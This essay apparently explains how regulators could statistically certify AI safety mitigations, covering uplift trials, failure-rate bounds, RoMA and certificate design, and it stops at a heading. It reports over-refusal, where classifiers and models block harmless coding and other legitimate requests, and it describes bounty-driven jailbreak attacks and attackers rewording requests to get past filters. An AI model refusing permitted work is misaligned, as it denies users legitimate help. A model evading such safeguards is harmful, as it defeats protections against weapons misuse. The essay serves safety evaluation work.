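Beating the original model is much easier than reaching a minimum effect. In two comparisons on sycophancy, the full team of agents closed 23.3% and 29.4% of the gap on the benchmarks it was trying to improve. Both figures are well below a 50% minimum, but they are geometric means, which never exceed the ordinary average, so the ordinary average could be somewhat higher.

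### Randomised trials with people

Benchmarks measure a model's answers, but many harms depend on what people do with those answers. Researchers can test this by randomly assigning people to use different AIs, so that any other differences between the groups are due to chance.

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial of this kind with 153 people who had little laboratory experience. For eight weeks in the summer of 2025, the participants worked on tasks that model producing a virus from a known genetic sequence. Of these, 76 had ordinary internet access, and the other 77 could also use leading AI models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI.

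Four people in the AI group (5.2%) completed the core tasks, compared with five in the internet group (6.6%), a ratio of 0.79 with a 95% interval of 0.24 to 2.62. The data are compatible with AI cutting the success rate by three-quarters or multiplying it by more than two and a half. After seeing the results, Hong and colleagues pooled all five tasks in a statistical model and estimated that AI access multiplied success on a typical task by 1.4, with a still wide interval of 0.74 to 2.62.

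The trial measured the hazard from models running without safety classifiers (smaller AI models that block dangerous exchanges). No group used a protected version, so the trial did not measure a mitigation, but its results suggest how hard a mitigation trial would be. A perfect access rule would have blocked AI completely, leaving everyone with only the internet. On the pooled estimate, its effect would have been about 30% (1 − 1/1.42), with an interval from −35% to 62%, so even this rule would have failed a 50%/30% rule. If a safeguard truly cut a 5.2% success rate by 60%, researchers would need about 800 people in each group for the lower bound to reach 30%.

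Easier tasks produce more successes to count, but they are less directly related to the harm. In the AI group, 68.8% grew cells to the required standard, compared with 55.3% in the internet group. The difference narrowly missed statistical significance overall but was significant among people who attended at least 35 of the 39 sessions. However, growing cells is only one step in the process, and the gain didn't extend to the core tasks as a whole.

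In *Evaluating Human-AI Safety*, Vaccaro, Song and colleagues (2026) argue that missing a danger in these trials is worse than raising a false alarm. They recommend recruiting enough people to have a 95% chance of detecting the smallest increase in harmful ability that matters. If the difference is not significant, they recommend testing whether the effect lies within limits set beforehand. Their example of an increase that matters is a fivefold one. The interval for the main outcome in Hong and colleagues' trial has an upper limit of 2.62, so the trial is evidence against a fivefold increase but not against a doubling.

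These trials can take months, and the models change faster than that. Hong and colleagues tested models from mid-2025, and by September 2026 Anthropic had judged that Mythos 5.1 could meaningfully help someone with basic technical training to make a known chemical or biological weapon.

Developers also hire people to attack their safeguards, usually without random assignment. In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) offered bounties for jailbreaks of several generations of Anthropic's classifiers. They counted an attack as a high-risk vulnerability if it got more than five of eight dangerous questions answered in at least half the detail an unprotected model would give. Attackers found 13 such vulnerabilities in 695,000 attempts on the older system and one in 198,000 attempts on the newest.

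The rate of vulnerabilities per attempt was 73% lower than with the older classifiers. But there were only 14 vulnerabilities in total, so an exact method for small counts gives a 95% interval from roughly an 80% increase to a 99% reduction. Even that interval is probably too narrow, because attackers learn from earlier attempts. The two systems also guarded different models, Claude Sonnet 3.7 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, so the classifiers may not account for the whole difference.

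### Before and after deployment

Records from a live product include real users and requests that testers might not think of, but other things change along with the mitigation. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes how the company released Claude Fable 5 on 9 June, suspended it three days later because of a US export order, and planned to restore it on 1 July with a new cybersecurity classifier. On 7 August, Anthropic announced an update to the biology classifier. Comparing June with August would mix the effects of both classifiers with any change in who was using the model. Anthropic had also replaced Claude Opus 4.8 with Opus 5 as the less capable model that takes over when a request is blocked.

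Live records also tend to omit the harm itself, because a harmful request that gets past a classifier usually leaves no flag to count. Blocked requests are easy to count, so published figures often describe a safeguard's burden on users instead of its benefit. *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (Anthropic, 2026) mainly reports that the August update reduced biology-related fallbacks, in which the weaker model takes over, by about 85%. Anthropic says it verified that the new classifier would still "generally trigger" on harmful and dual-use research content, but gives no rate. Outsiders therefore can't tell how much of the reduction came from better accuracy and how much from blocking less.

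A shadow deployment avoids some of these problems. The developer runs a classifier on live traffic and records what it would have blocked, without blocking anything. Cunningham and colleagues did this for a month with their newest system. A developer could run an old and a new classifier this way on the same traffic to get a paired comparison on real requests. But attackers have no reason to adapt to a classifier that never blocks them, so the results may overstate how well it would work once it starts blocking requests.

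Another option is to switch the mitigation on for a random half of accounts, so that any other change affects both halves equally. For a severe harm, though, leaving half the accounts unprotected may be unacceptable.

### Relative and absolute effects

The effect is a relative measure, so it doesn't show how much harm a mitigation prevents. Anthropic's *Claude 4.1 System Card* reports that the share of harmless responses to requests that break the company's rules rose from 97.27% for Claude Opus 4 to 98.76% for Opus 4.1. The harm rate fell by 55%, but that is only 1.5 percentage points, or about 15 harmful responses per 1,000 requests. Halving the 41% of jailbreak requests that GPT-5.6 Sol failed to refuse would be a smaller relative effect, but it would prevent 205 harmful responses per 1,000 requests.

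Within one setting, absolute reduction and relative effect always rank mitigations the same way, because the absolute reduction is the starting harm rate multiplied by the relative effect. Across several settings, the rankings can differ. Suppose a product has two settings, each with 1,000 harmful requests. Without a filter, the first produces 400 harmful answers and the second produces 20.

| Filter | Effect in first setting | Effect in second setting | Average effect | Harmful answers prevented |
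|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | 35% | 85% | 60% | 157 of 420 |
| Q | 60% | 40% | 50% | 248 of 420 |

Both filters meet a 50% minimum and a 30% floor. P has the higher average effect, but Q prevents more than one and a half times as much harm as P. A regulator could instead weight each setting by the harm it produces without a filter, which would lower P's average to 37%, below the minimum. The second setting would then barely affect the average, so its users would have to rely on the floor for protection.

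### The cost in refused harmless requests

A developer can often increase a classifier's effect without improving the classifier, by lowering the score at which it blocks a request. Anthropic does this deliberately, blocking some requests that are probably harmless as a "safety margin". It made this margin larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier model. Its new cybersecurity classifier blocked one reported jailbreak technique in more than 99% of cases, but it also flagged harmless coding requests more often, though Anthropic doesn't say how much more often. Training can produce the same trade-off. Anthropic found that, on cybersecurity-related coding tests, Claude Sonnet 5 refused malicious requests much more reliably than Sonnet 4.6 but also refused more legitimate ones.

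An effect is hard to interpret without the rate at which the classifier wrongly refuses requests at the same setting. *Beyond AUROC* (2026) recommends fixing a strict limit on false alarms and reporting how much of each type of attack the detector catches within that limit. It also recommends checking the false-alarm rate on realistic harmless traffic, because a limit set on one collection of requests may not hold on another. Cunningham and colleagues set two of their systems to refuse 0.1% of a public collection of chats. On Anthropic's traffic, one refused 0.073% and the other 0.038%.

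Small differences in these rates affect many people because harmless requests vastly outnumber harmful ones. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) reported that Anthropic's first version raised refusals by 0.38 percentage points in a sample of 5,000 conversations. The newest system flagged 0.05% of traffic in its shadow deployment. Per million requests, that is 3,800 extra refusals for the first version and 500 flagged requests for the newest.

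That comparison overstates the progress. When Cunningham and colleagues built their own version of the older design, it refused only 0.073% of production traffic, so on a like-for-like basis the newest design cut refusals by about a third. Two intermediate designs refused even less traffic than the newest one, at 0.038% and 0.036%, but attackers found vulnerabilities in them at a higher rate.

Some safeguards may make a model both safer and less likely to refuse harmless requests. OpenAI's *Safety overview GPT-6 Astra* claims that Astra handles unsafe requests more safely than GPT-5.6 Sol while refusing fewer harmless ones. To check such a claim, testers need harmless requests on sensitive subjects, since general ability tests can miss these refusals. In their main experiments, Chen and colleagues rejected a training method only if the model became significantly worse at maths, college-level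 knowledge or following instructions, so a method that taught the model to refuse ordinary questions about medicines or computer security could have passed.

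## How many trials does it take to bound the chance of failure?

Measuring the average effect covers only the first part of the test. For the second, testers have to show that failures are rare, often without having seen any. A clean run, meaning a set of trials without a failure, puts an upper limit on the failure rate but never proves that the rate is zero. A longer clean run lowers that limit.

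### The bound after a clean run

The arithmetic behind the nuclear engineers' 95/95 rule gives an upper bound on the chance of failure after any number of trials without a failure. If a system fails on each independent trial with an unknown probability p, the chance of no failures in n trials is (1 − p)ⁿ. Testers rule out every value of p that would make this chance smaller than α, so they can say with confidence 1 − α that p is at most 1 − α^(1/n).

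At 95% confidence, 59 trials without a failure bound the failure rate at 5%, 299 bound it at 1% and 2,995 bound it at 0.1%. For small rates, the bound is close to 3/n, where n is the number of trials (the rule of three), so a tenfold lower bound takes about ten times as many trials. Raising the confidence from 95% to 99% takes far fewer extra trials, increasing the number needed for the 5% bound only from 59 to 90.

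### Allowing some failures

If k of the n trials fail, the upper bound is the value of p at which k or fewer failures would occur with probability α:

Σ C(n, i) × pⁱ × (1 − p)ⁿ⁻ⁱ = α, summing from i = 0 to k

Here C(n, i) is the number of ways to pick i trials out of n. Clopper and Pearson published this method in 1934. Statisticians call it exact because it uses the true distribution of the number of failures instead of a bell-curve approximation. With three failures in 200 trials, the observed rate is 1.5% and the 95% upper bound is 3.8%.

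Testers can decide in advance how many failures to allow. The table shows how many trials they then need at 95% confidence.

| Failures allowed | Trials for a 5% bound | Trials for a 1% bound | Trials for a 0.1% bound | Chance of passing the 5% test with a true rate of 1% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 59 | 299 | 2,995 | 55% |
| 1 | 93 | 473 | 4,742 | 76% |
| 2 | 124 | 628 | 6,294 | 87% |
| 5 | 208 | 1,049 | 10,511 | 98% |

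The last column matters most to developers. A mitigation with a failure rate one-fifth of what the standard allows often fails the 59-trial test, but it nearly always passes a 208-trial test that allows up to five failures.

These figures are one-sided, because a certificate needs only an upper limit. *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models* (Nazeri, Schmuck and colleagues, 2026) uses the two-sided version, which splits α between an upper and a lower limit. With that version, 59 clean trials bound the failure rate at 6.1%, and a 5% bound takes 72 clean trials. A regulator would have to specify which version it means.

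Levy and Perl's proposed certificate relies on Hoeffding's inequality instead. With confidence 1 − α, the true rate is no higher than:

observed rate + √(ln(1/α) / 2n)

After a clean run, a bound of δ therefore takes ln(1/α) / (2δ²) trials. Because δ is squared, a bound ten times lower takes a hundred times as many trials. For a 5% bound at 95% confidence, testers need 600 clean trials instead of 59. For a bound of one in a billion at 99% confidence, they need about 2.3 × 10¹⁸, compared with 4.6 × 10⁹ by the exact method. At a thousand trials a second, that would take 73 million years, compared with 53 days by the exact method.

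Hoeffding's inequality holds for any score between 0 and 1, so it has to allow for the largest variance such scores can have. Yes-or-no outcomes vary far less when failures are rare. The inequality is useful when a judge grades harm on a scale, but when testers count failures, the exact bound is always at least as tight.

### Counting settings instead of prompts

The floor limits the share of settings that fail, so n in these formulas is the number of settings that testers drew independently from the operational domain.

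Suppose testers can run 59,000 prompts. If they spread them over 59 settings and find no failures, they can bound the share of failing settings at 5%. With only ten settings and no failures, the bound is 26%, however many prompts they run in each.

Prompts still matter, because testers can misjudge a setting. Let q be the true share of failing settings, and let γ be the largest chance that a failing setting looks acceptable. Each setting then shows a failure with probability at least q(1 − γ), and a clean run bounds this product. If the testers accept a setting only when a 95% lower limit on the effect is above the floor, γ is 5%, and they need 62 clean settings instead of 59. If they accept any setting where the estimated effect is above the floor, γ can be about 50%, and they need 119.

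The stricter check takes many prompts per setting. Mitigation B from the earlier example reduces harmful answers from 50% to 20% in every setting, an effect of 60%, so it should clear a 30% floor. With 200 prompts per version, it has about a 97% chance of passing the check in any one setting, but only about a 16% chance of passing in all 62, as the check requires. With 360 prompts per version, the chance of passing in all 62 rises to about 94%, and the whole test takes roughly 45,000 trials.

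Published results don't always make the unit clear. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) discusses Anthropic's model card for Claude 2, which reported that four of 328 test prompts led to a response more harmful than a standard refusal. Kaur calculates a 95% interval of 0.33% to 3.09% for the share of prompts. The testers sampled five responses to each prompt, or 1,640 in all, but the card doesn't give the number of harmful responses. Nobody outside Anthropic can therefore work out the share of responses that were harmful, which is closer to what users experience.

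### Repeated attempts and the best of many

Retesting gives a bad mitigation more chances to pass. A mitigation that falls below the floor in 5% of settings has about a 63% chance of passing the 59-setting test at least once in 20 fresh attempts. The simplest remedy is the Bonferroni correction, which divides α by the number of attempts. With 20 attempts, each test runs at an α of 0.25% and needs 117 clean settings. This is only about twice the original 59, because the number of settings needed grows with the logarithm of 1/α.

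A regulator that doesn't know how many attempts to expect could give the first attempt half of α, the second a quarter, the third an eighth and so on. The total never exceeds α, however many times the developer tries again. For a 5% bound at 95% confidence overall, the first four attempts need 72, 86, 99 and 113 clean settings.

Extending a failed test is also retesting. Suppose a developer plans to test 59 settings, sees one failure and adds 34 more to reach the 93-setting version of the test. For a mitigation that fails in 5% of settings, the chance of passing rises from 4.8% to 7.5%.

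Choosing the best of many candidates, as Chen and colleagues' agents did, causes the same problem. If a developer tested 150 filters on 59 settings, and each filter truly failed in 5% of settings, about seven would pass all 59 by chance. The developer could correct for this by testing every filter at α/150, which requires 157 settings without a failure. It takes less testing to choose a winner on one set of settings and then test only that filter on 59 new ones. This works even if nobody recorded how many candidates there were, as long as the developer doesn't choose again after seeing the second result.

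### Showing that a dangerous capability is absent

Bukkapatnam and Karuturi (*When Can We Conclude a Dangerous Capability is Absent?*, ICML 2026) apply similar statistics to claims that a model can't do something dangerous. They work out when k successes in n independent trials justify concluding that the model's true success rate is below a threshold. Their power curves show how often a model whose true rate is below the threshold would pass.

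When they applied these tools to published evaluations, they found that several widely cited ones were too small to support the accompanying policy claims. Suppose the threshold is 1% and testers run 100 trials. A model with a success rate of exactly 1% still has a 37% chance of producing no successes, so even zero successes can't establish at 95% confidence that the rate is below 1%.

Bukkapatnam and Karuturi also describe a sequential test, which needs up to 40% fewer trials on average when the capability is absent. Testers update a likelihood ratio after every trial, which is the probability of the results so far if the system is safe, divided by their probability if it is unsafe.

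Suppose "safe" means a failure rate of 1% and "unsafe" means 5%. Each clean trial multiplies the likelihood ratio by 0.99/0.95, or about 1.04, and each failure multiplies it by 0.01/0.05, or one-fifth. The testers pass the system if the ratio reaches 20, which keeps the chance of passing an unsafe system to at most 5%. They reject it if the ratio falls to 0.1. A system with no failures passes after 73 trials, and each failure adds about 39 more. A safe system passes about 95% of the time, and its test takes about 110 trials on average. A fixed-size test with a similar chance of passing a safe system would take at least 153.

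Testing many capabilities at once brings back the problem of repeated attempts. A regulator who requires a model to pass every test needs no correction, for the same reason that the two-part test needs none. But if a developer reports on 20 capabilities separately, the risk of at least one false reassurance can grow as it does over 20 attempts. Bukkapatnam and Karuturi provide two corrections, Bonferroni's and a less strict one by Simes.

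### What a clean benchmark is worth as evidence

An upper bound excludes high failure rates, but it doesn't say how much a clean result should change someone's opinion of a system. Kaur calculates this by comparing two hypotheses, that the harm rate is p and that it is a fraction r of p. After n clean prompts, the odds in favour of the higher rate change by this factor:

Λ₀ = ((1 − p) / (1 − rp))ⁿ

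Kaur sets r at 0.5 because safety reports most often claim to have halved a harm. At p = 1%, each clean prompt multiplies the odds by about 0.995. It takes 138 clean prompts to halve the odds, 458 to cut them tenfold and 915 to cut them a hundredfold. At p = 0.1%, each of these reductions takes about ten times as many prompts.

The change in odds a regulator should require depends on how bad each kind of mistake is. If approving an unsafe system is 100 times as bad as an unnecessary delay, and both hypotheses start out equally likely, a clean run has to cut the odds that the system is unsafe a hundredfold. For a harm rate of 0.01%, that takes 92,097 prompts.

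Kaur then assumes that no evaluation can exceed 100,000 independent trials. Even 100,000 trials without a failure can't halve the odds if p is below about 1.4 × 10⁻⁵, or one in 72,000. Kaur argues that for harms in this range, developers should stop building larger benchmarks and rely on other kinds of evidence.

The ceiling of 100,000 trials is an assumption about cost, and automated testing could exceed it. With 10 million independent trials, the boundary would fall to about 1.4 × 10⁻⁷, but related prompts carry less information than independent ones, so using them would raise it. The result also holds only for a fixed scoring rule. A stricter rule that counted borderline answers as harmful would give a higher rate, which could make a harm frequent enough to test for, but the count would then include less serious events.

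The number of trials depends on p, the failure rate that testers need to rule out, though Kaur sometimes describes p as a harm's true rate. A system that fails once in 10 million requests would almost certainly pass a test with a limit of 0.01%, which takes 29,956 trials without a failure. The impossibility result applies when the limit itself is extremely low.

Kaur also compared eight widely used evaluation suites with these requirements. Seven have at least the 299 prompts needed for a 1% bound, but even the largest, with 2,100, is too small for a 0.1% bound. The suites' chances of detecting that a new model has halved a 1% harm rate range from 15% to 59%, and reaching 80% would take about 3,679 prompts per model. This comparison needs far more prompts than an upper bound because both models' rates are uncertain.

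Kaur assumes the harm rates, so the audit uses only the size of each suite. One of the eight suites consists of harmless prompts that test for excessive refusal, and another is a multiple-choice test. The audit therefore shows the most that suites of these sizes could detect.

Kaur claims that a clean result can be stronger evidence than a single failure. With 520 prompts and p = 1%, it is 1.4 times as strong. But one failure also favours the safer hypothesis in that case, because a system with a 1% harm rate would fail about five times. At p = 0.1%, a single failure does count against the system, and it carries 1.7 times as much evidence as a clean result.

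A benchmark run with no failures also bounds the harm rate only for prompts like those in the benchmark. Kaur compared two popular benchmarks with 9,089 real user queries and found that the benchmark prompts resembled each other more than three times as closely as they resembled the queries. The queries came from ordinary use, so the comparison doesn't show how well the benchmarks represent real attacks. Kaur knows of no large public collection of real attacks.

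### Very low failure rates

Engineers who certified aircraft software ran into the same limits in the 1990s. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, Butler and Finelli of NASA considered a system allowed to fail only once in a billion ten-hour missions. A test of a single copy would have to run for an average of 1.14 million years to see one failure. With 10,000 copies running at once, it would still take an average of 114 years.

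*Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* (Littlewood and Strigini, 1993) reached the same conclusion with Bayesian statistics, in which testers start with a degree of belief and update it. If they start with no particular belief and see t₀ hours without failure, the chance of another t hours without failure is t₀/(t₀ + t). The chance that the system will run for as long again is therefore one half, so testers need to see a billion hours without failure to have even odds of a billion more.

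Evaluators could do less testing if they had good reason to trust the system beforehand, but Littlewood and Strigini found that such reasons are usually weak. Suppose a development method has produced ten systems and all ten met the standard. If we start with no particular belief about the method's success rate, the chance that the next system will also meet the standard is 11/12, or about 92%.

Each repair may introduce a new fault, so testers have to see a long clean run after the last repair before they can trust the repaired system. A developer who patches a filter after every failure can't simply add the earlier clean trials to the later ones. Repairs also bring diminishing returns, because testers tend to find the most frequent faults first. In one system that Littlewood and Strigini analysed, the average time between failures rose less than fourfold while the total testing time rose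 almost twelvefold.

AI filters are easier to test than flight controls in one respect, because developers can run them on many prompts at once without waiting for users. Butler and Finelli made an exception for such systems. If a system receives one input a day in use and a test takes a tenth of a second, testing cuts the average wait for a failure from over a million years to 1.32 years.

Heavy use further increases the number of trials needed. Suppose a chatbot receives 10,000 harmful requests a day and a regulator will tolerate an average of one harmful answer a year. That is one failure per 3.65 million harmful requests, so by the rule of three, testers need about 11 million trials without a failure, or three times the number of harmful requests the chatbot receives in a year.

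Littlewood and Strigini (2011), in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, wrote that their basic message still held, although faster computers had made very large simulated tests feasible. They argued that with that many trials, the main doubt becomes whether the test environment and the method of recognising failures are trustworthy. They also denied having set a universal limit on what testing can show, such as one failure in 10,000 or 100,000 uses. The limit depends on the system and on the evidence people can collect about it.

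### Searching for failures

Random testing spends most of its trials on inputs where nothing goes wrong. DNV's *Why rare failures matter for the assurance of embodied AI*, an article from a company that certifies ships and industrial systems, describes a more efficient method:

1. A statistical model predicts which conditions cause failures, and testers use it to choose informative tests.
2. The testers draw some further tests from the risky conditions and the rest from ordinary ones.
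3. They weight each result by how likely that test was under ordinary conditions, divided by how likely they were to draw it.

The weighted results give an estimate of the ordinary failure rate and an upper bound on it. In simulations of a drone and a car's cruise control, these bounds were tighter than those from random testing.

Testers may need far fewer trials if they know where failures can occur. Suppose a filter can fail only on one kind of request, which accounts for one in every 1,000. Testers can then bound the overall failure rate at one in 100,000 with 299 clean trials on that kind of request. With requests drawn at random, they would need 299,572.

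This advantage disappears if failures could be anywhere. Testers who sample some requests more often have to sample others less often, so a clean run is weaker evidence about the requests they sampled less. To guard against this, DNV recommends keeping part of the testing budget for ordinary conditions. It also warns that the bound depends on a realistic simulator and an accurate description of ordinary use. Nobody has such a description of the requests that attackers will send to a chatbot, so testers would have trouble calculating the weights.

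Kaur extends the likelihood-ratio argument to skilled attackers searching for failures. A campaign in which each attempt builds on the last counts as one trial, however many prompts it contains. Suppose a campaign would break 90% of unsafe systems and 10% of safe ones. If it fails to break a system, the odds that the system is unsafe fall to a ninth of what they were, about the same reduction as from 4,400 clean benchmark prompts at a harm rate of 0.1%. If it would instead break 85% of safe systems, its failure to break this one reduces the odds by only a third.

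Kaur chose these percentages for illustration. Testers could estimate the first one only by running the same campaign against a model they already know to be dangerous, and Kaur says developers almost never report such a result. Even with good estimates, the campaign changes only the odds that the model is safe, and doesn't produce a failure rate that a regulator could compare with δ.

A search can also prove that a failure rate is at least a certain size. Nazeri and colleagues do this for a language model's answers to one fixed prompt. The model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time and assigns a probability to each possible next token, so multiplying the probabilities of the tokens in an answer gives the exact probability of that answer. The possible answers form a tree too large to explore fully, so they look for harmful branches using latent features, which are patterns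 in the model's internal activity that differ between harmful and harmless answers. The failure rate is at least the sum of the probabilities of the harmful branches they find.

The true probability of a harmful answer can't be lower than this sum, because the unexplored branches can only add to it. The bound therefore holds even if the search is poor, though it will be weaker. For one prompt to a small Llama model, random sampling with a budget of 1,000 tokens found no harmful answers, so the Clopper-Pearson interval ran from zero to 5.2%. With the same budget, the search gave a proven lower bound of four in 10 million.

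A lower bound justifies refusing a certificate only if it is above δ, and it can never justify granting one, since the true rate may be far higher. Nazeri and colleagues write that the harmful answers they found show the model can't be certified for safety, but a harm probability of four in 10 million would meet the standard for any δ above that. The proof also assumes the judge's labels are correct, and in three of the experiments the judge only checked whether an answer contained a word or phrase from a short list.

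## How could a regulator turn a failure bound into a certificate?

To turn an upper bound on a failure rate into a certificate, someone must first decide how low the bound must be and which inputs it covers. In Levy and Perl's proposal, a public authority makes both choices in the first stage. In the second stage, testers calculate the bound and compare it with δ, the tolerated failure probability.

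The stages are separate because choosing δ is a value judgment. Levy and Perl compare it to setting a speed limit, which reflects how many accidents a society will accept in exchange for mobility. Developers can't derive δ from test data, and if they chose it after seeing their results, they could always pick a value that their system meets. Once an authority has published both choices, an outside tester can repeat the test without seeing inside the system.

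### Estimating failures around one image

Stage two uses a method called RoMA (Robustness Measurement and Assessment). Levy and Katz (2021), in *RoMA*, developed it for image classifiers, which give each possible category a confidence score. It estimates how often small random changes to an image, such as those from a scratched lens, would cause a confident mistake:

1. Testers take one image and make about 1,000 randomly altered copies, with a limit on the size of the changes.
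2. They run each copy through the classifier and record the highest confidence score for any wrong category.
3. They test whether these scores follow a normal distribution (a bell curve).
4. If the scores don't, the testers apply a mathematical transformation that often makes them normal, and test again. If that fails too, RoMA gives no estimate.
5. Otherwise, they use the fitted curve to calculate the probability that a score exceeds a threshold, such as 60% confidence.

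In one of Levy and Katz's examples, the wrong-category scores averaged 49.9%, with a standard deviation of 5.9 points. The 60% threshold was about 1.7 standard deviations above the average, so the model would confidently misclassify about 4% of altered copies. Testers could measure a rate that high by counting failures. The curve is useful when failures are too rare to appear in the sample.

### From one image to a whole system

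In *gRoMA*, Levy, Yerushalmi and Katz (2023) extended RoMA from single images to whole categories. They ran it on 100 images from each of ten categories and averaged the robustness scores for each category. The averages ranged from 99.52% for cats and ships to 99.91% for aeroplanes. They then used Hoeffding's inequality to bound the chance that an average was wrong by more than five percentage points.

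That five-point margin is far too wide for certifying rare failures, since a measured failure rate of 0.09% could really be about 5%. The margin also depends on an assumption about how much individual scores can vary. Hoeffding's inequality requires a limit on that variation, and a robustness score can be anything from 0% to 100%. With that range and 100 images, there is up to a 61% chance that the average is more than five points too high. Levy, Yerushalmi and Katz reported a chance of at most 0.16% because they assumed a normal distribution and used a range of five standard deviations on either side of the mean.

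The scores also exclude images that the classifier got wrong before anyone altered them, so every category scored above 99.5% even though the classifier misclassified 6.3% of ordinary test images. If testers certified a car's camera this way, a pedestrian it missed in clear weather would not count as a failure. A certificate would have to add the ordinary error rate.

Levy and Perl apply the scheme to an automatic emergency braking system that has to recognise pedestrians. They set δ at one failure in a billion hours and treat it as a risk budget to divide among different conditions:

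P(total) ≈ Σ ωᵢ × P(failure in condition i) ≤ δ

Here ωᵢ is the exposure weight, or how often the system meets condition i. Their three conditions are glare, a scratched lens and electronic noise from an ageing sensor. They set the weight for sensor noise at 1, because it is always present, but give no numbers for the other two. The other figures in the table below are hypothetical and show how a budget would work.

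| Condition | Share of driving time | Failures allowed per billion hours in that condition | Share of the budget |
|---|---|---|---|
| Glare | 5% | 8 | 0.4 |
| Scratched lens | 1% | 30 | 0.3 |
| Sensor noise | 100% | 0.3 | 0.3 |

The shares add up to the one failure allowed. If lenses were actually scratched 5% of the time, that condition alone would use 1.5 times the whole budget. The sum also leaves out combinations, such as glare on a scratched lens, and any unlisted conditions. Because the total relies on three bounds, each needs a smaller α, such as a third of the overall error rate.

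### Can a normal curve support a one-in-a-billion claim?

Levy and Perl write that the braking case shows their statistics hold "under industrially realistic conditions", but they report no test images, failure rate or bound. They leave certification of a real system to future work.

In a real test, using a normal curve to estimate such a small failure probability would be unreliable. A probability of one in a billion corresponds to a threshold six standard deviations above the average score. The highest score among 1,000 altered copies is typically only about 3.2 standard deviations above the average, so testers would have to extend the curve well beyond their data. Even if the scores were exactly normal, chance variation in 1,000 copies could make the estimated failure probability about five times too high or too low.

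The error could be much larger if the curve is wrong far from the average. Suppose one altered copy in a million makes the classifier confidently wrong. Testers who make 1,000 copies of each of 100 images have about a 90% chance of never seeing one. The scores they see could still pass the normality test, even though the true failure rate is 1,000 times the limit. Levy and Perl acknowledge that missing a narrow weakness like this would lead testers to certify an unsafe system.

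In *Towards Robust LLMs*, Levy, Ashrov and Katz (2025) compared RoMA's estimates for six small networks with the exact failure rates, which they calculated using a slow algorithm. RoMA came within one percentage point of the exact rates. Those networks failed on between 10.6% and 95.4% of inputs, so an error of one percentage point matters little, but it is ten million times a limit of one in a billion. They also ran RoMA on five networks for avoiding aircraft collisions, which failed much less often, but the exact algorithm didn't finish within 24 hours on any of them.

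Other researchers have tested extrapolation on events that really are rare. Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, ran small language models on about four billion random inputs to find outputs with probabilities between one in a billion and one in 100,000. They then tried to estimate these probabilities from about 65,000 runs. Methods that extrapolated from fitted distributions, including a simple normal curve, did better than counting how often the output appeared. Importance sampling, in which testers search for risky inputs and then correct for having favoured them, generally did better still. *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (2026) compared methods on simple random networks. Normal extrapolation also did better than counting there, but at very low probabilities no method did significantly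 better than always answering zero.

Fitting a different curve doesn't necessarily help. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025) proposes extrapolating from only the riskiest inputs in an evaluation. Schwarzer and Niekum tried this in *Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (2026), using real user prompts marked as toxic and measuring the probability that a model's answer began with an offensive word. The forecast was too low for all eleven models. Such errors can occur when a rare kind of input appears in deployment but not in the evaluation, and no curve fitted to the evaluation can correct for that. Schwarzer and Niekum instead fine-tuned models to make their worst failures easier to forecast. This cut the squared forecast error by factors of 14 to 60 in their two main experiments, so developers might one day prepare a model for certification this way.

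RoMA also covers only accidental failures. Levy and Katz compare their approach to estimating how often a jet engine breaks down, and assume that nobody deliberately chooses the changes to the input. That is reasonable when a scratched lens distorts an image, but people who want a harmful answer from a chatbot will reword a request until one version works. If one random rewording in a million gets past a filter, an attacker who learns from each refusal may find it in far fewer than a million attempts.

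### Narrowing, counting and recertifying

Scores often aren't normally distributed, and Levy and Perl offer two remedies. In Levy and Katz's experiments, fewer than 13% of images produced normally distributed scores at first, and RoMA still returned no result for about one image in ten after transforming the scores.

One remedy is to narrow the domain. When Levy, Ashrov and Katz tested language models that label sentences as positive or negative, typing errors produced scores that weren't normally distributed, even after the transformation. Replacing words with similar ones produced normally distributed scores for 75–82% of sentences. A regulator could therefore certify a model for changes of wording and mark typing errors as uncertified. This is honest if the gap is visible, but users will still make typing errors, and a developer could keep narrowing the domain until only easy inputs are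 left.

The other remedy is to test every possible case, which requires no curve. Levy, Ashrov and Katz did this for typing errors and found a robustness of 94.61% for one model, close to the 94.44% they had estimated from a sample. This was feasible because they changed only one character at a time. A sentence of 100 letters has 2,500 possible single-letter errors but about 3.1 million possible pairs of errors, so testing every case soon becomes impractical as the number of errors per sentence grows.

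Because a certificate applies to one version of a system in one domain, Levy and Perl would require a new test whenever either changes materially. Between tests, a monitor would detect conditions outside the domain, such as extreme weather, and make the car perform a safe fallback manoeuvre. A chatbot could similarly decline requests in languages that its certificate doesn't cover. If a system fails the test, Levy and Perl expect its developers to retrain it on the weak spots and try again. Like any retest, each new attempt would need fresh data and a smaller α.

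Lavi (2026) points out in *The Pre-Action Legitimacy Gap in AI Systems* that even a correct certificate covers only a system's failure rate across many decisions. A low average error rate doesn't help someone whose account a platform wrongly suspends. Lavi proposes an additional check before each consequential action, with a list of conditions that must all hold however confident the system is.

### Adapting the scheme to mitigations

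For a mitigation, the authority has to settle more before testing begins:

- **The thresholds.** These are the minimum expected effect (m), the floor (f), the tolerated failure probability (δ) and the certificate's error rate (α).
- **The comparison condition.** Suppose a filter lets harmful answers through on 1% of harmful requests. Its effect is 80% if the model without it fails on 5% of them, but 95% if the developer compares it with an older model that fails on 20%. The fairest comparison is usually the same model, with every other safeguard in place.
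- **The settings.** The authority needs a list of languages, user groups, tasks and types of harm, along with a weight for each. Testers should choose which to test at random from the list.
- **The outcome measure.** The authority also has to say what counts as harmful, who or what judges it, and how many harmless requests the mitigation may block.

A fixed list of settings reduces the testing required. If the list has 200 equally weighted settings and δ is 5%, at most ten may fall below the floor. If testers draw 47 at random and all clear the floor, they can be 95% confident that no more than ten of the 200 fail. With an unlimited range of settings, they would need 59 passes and no failures. Both figures assume that testers measure the effect in each setting accurately. But the certificate would apply only to the settings on the list.

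The developer knows the product best and could propose the list of settings, but it has an incentive to leave out those where its mitigation is weak. The authority should therefore approve the list and check it against records of actual use. People in small language communities or other groups who could lose protection should also have a say in the weights.

### Where the numbers could come from

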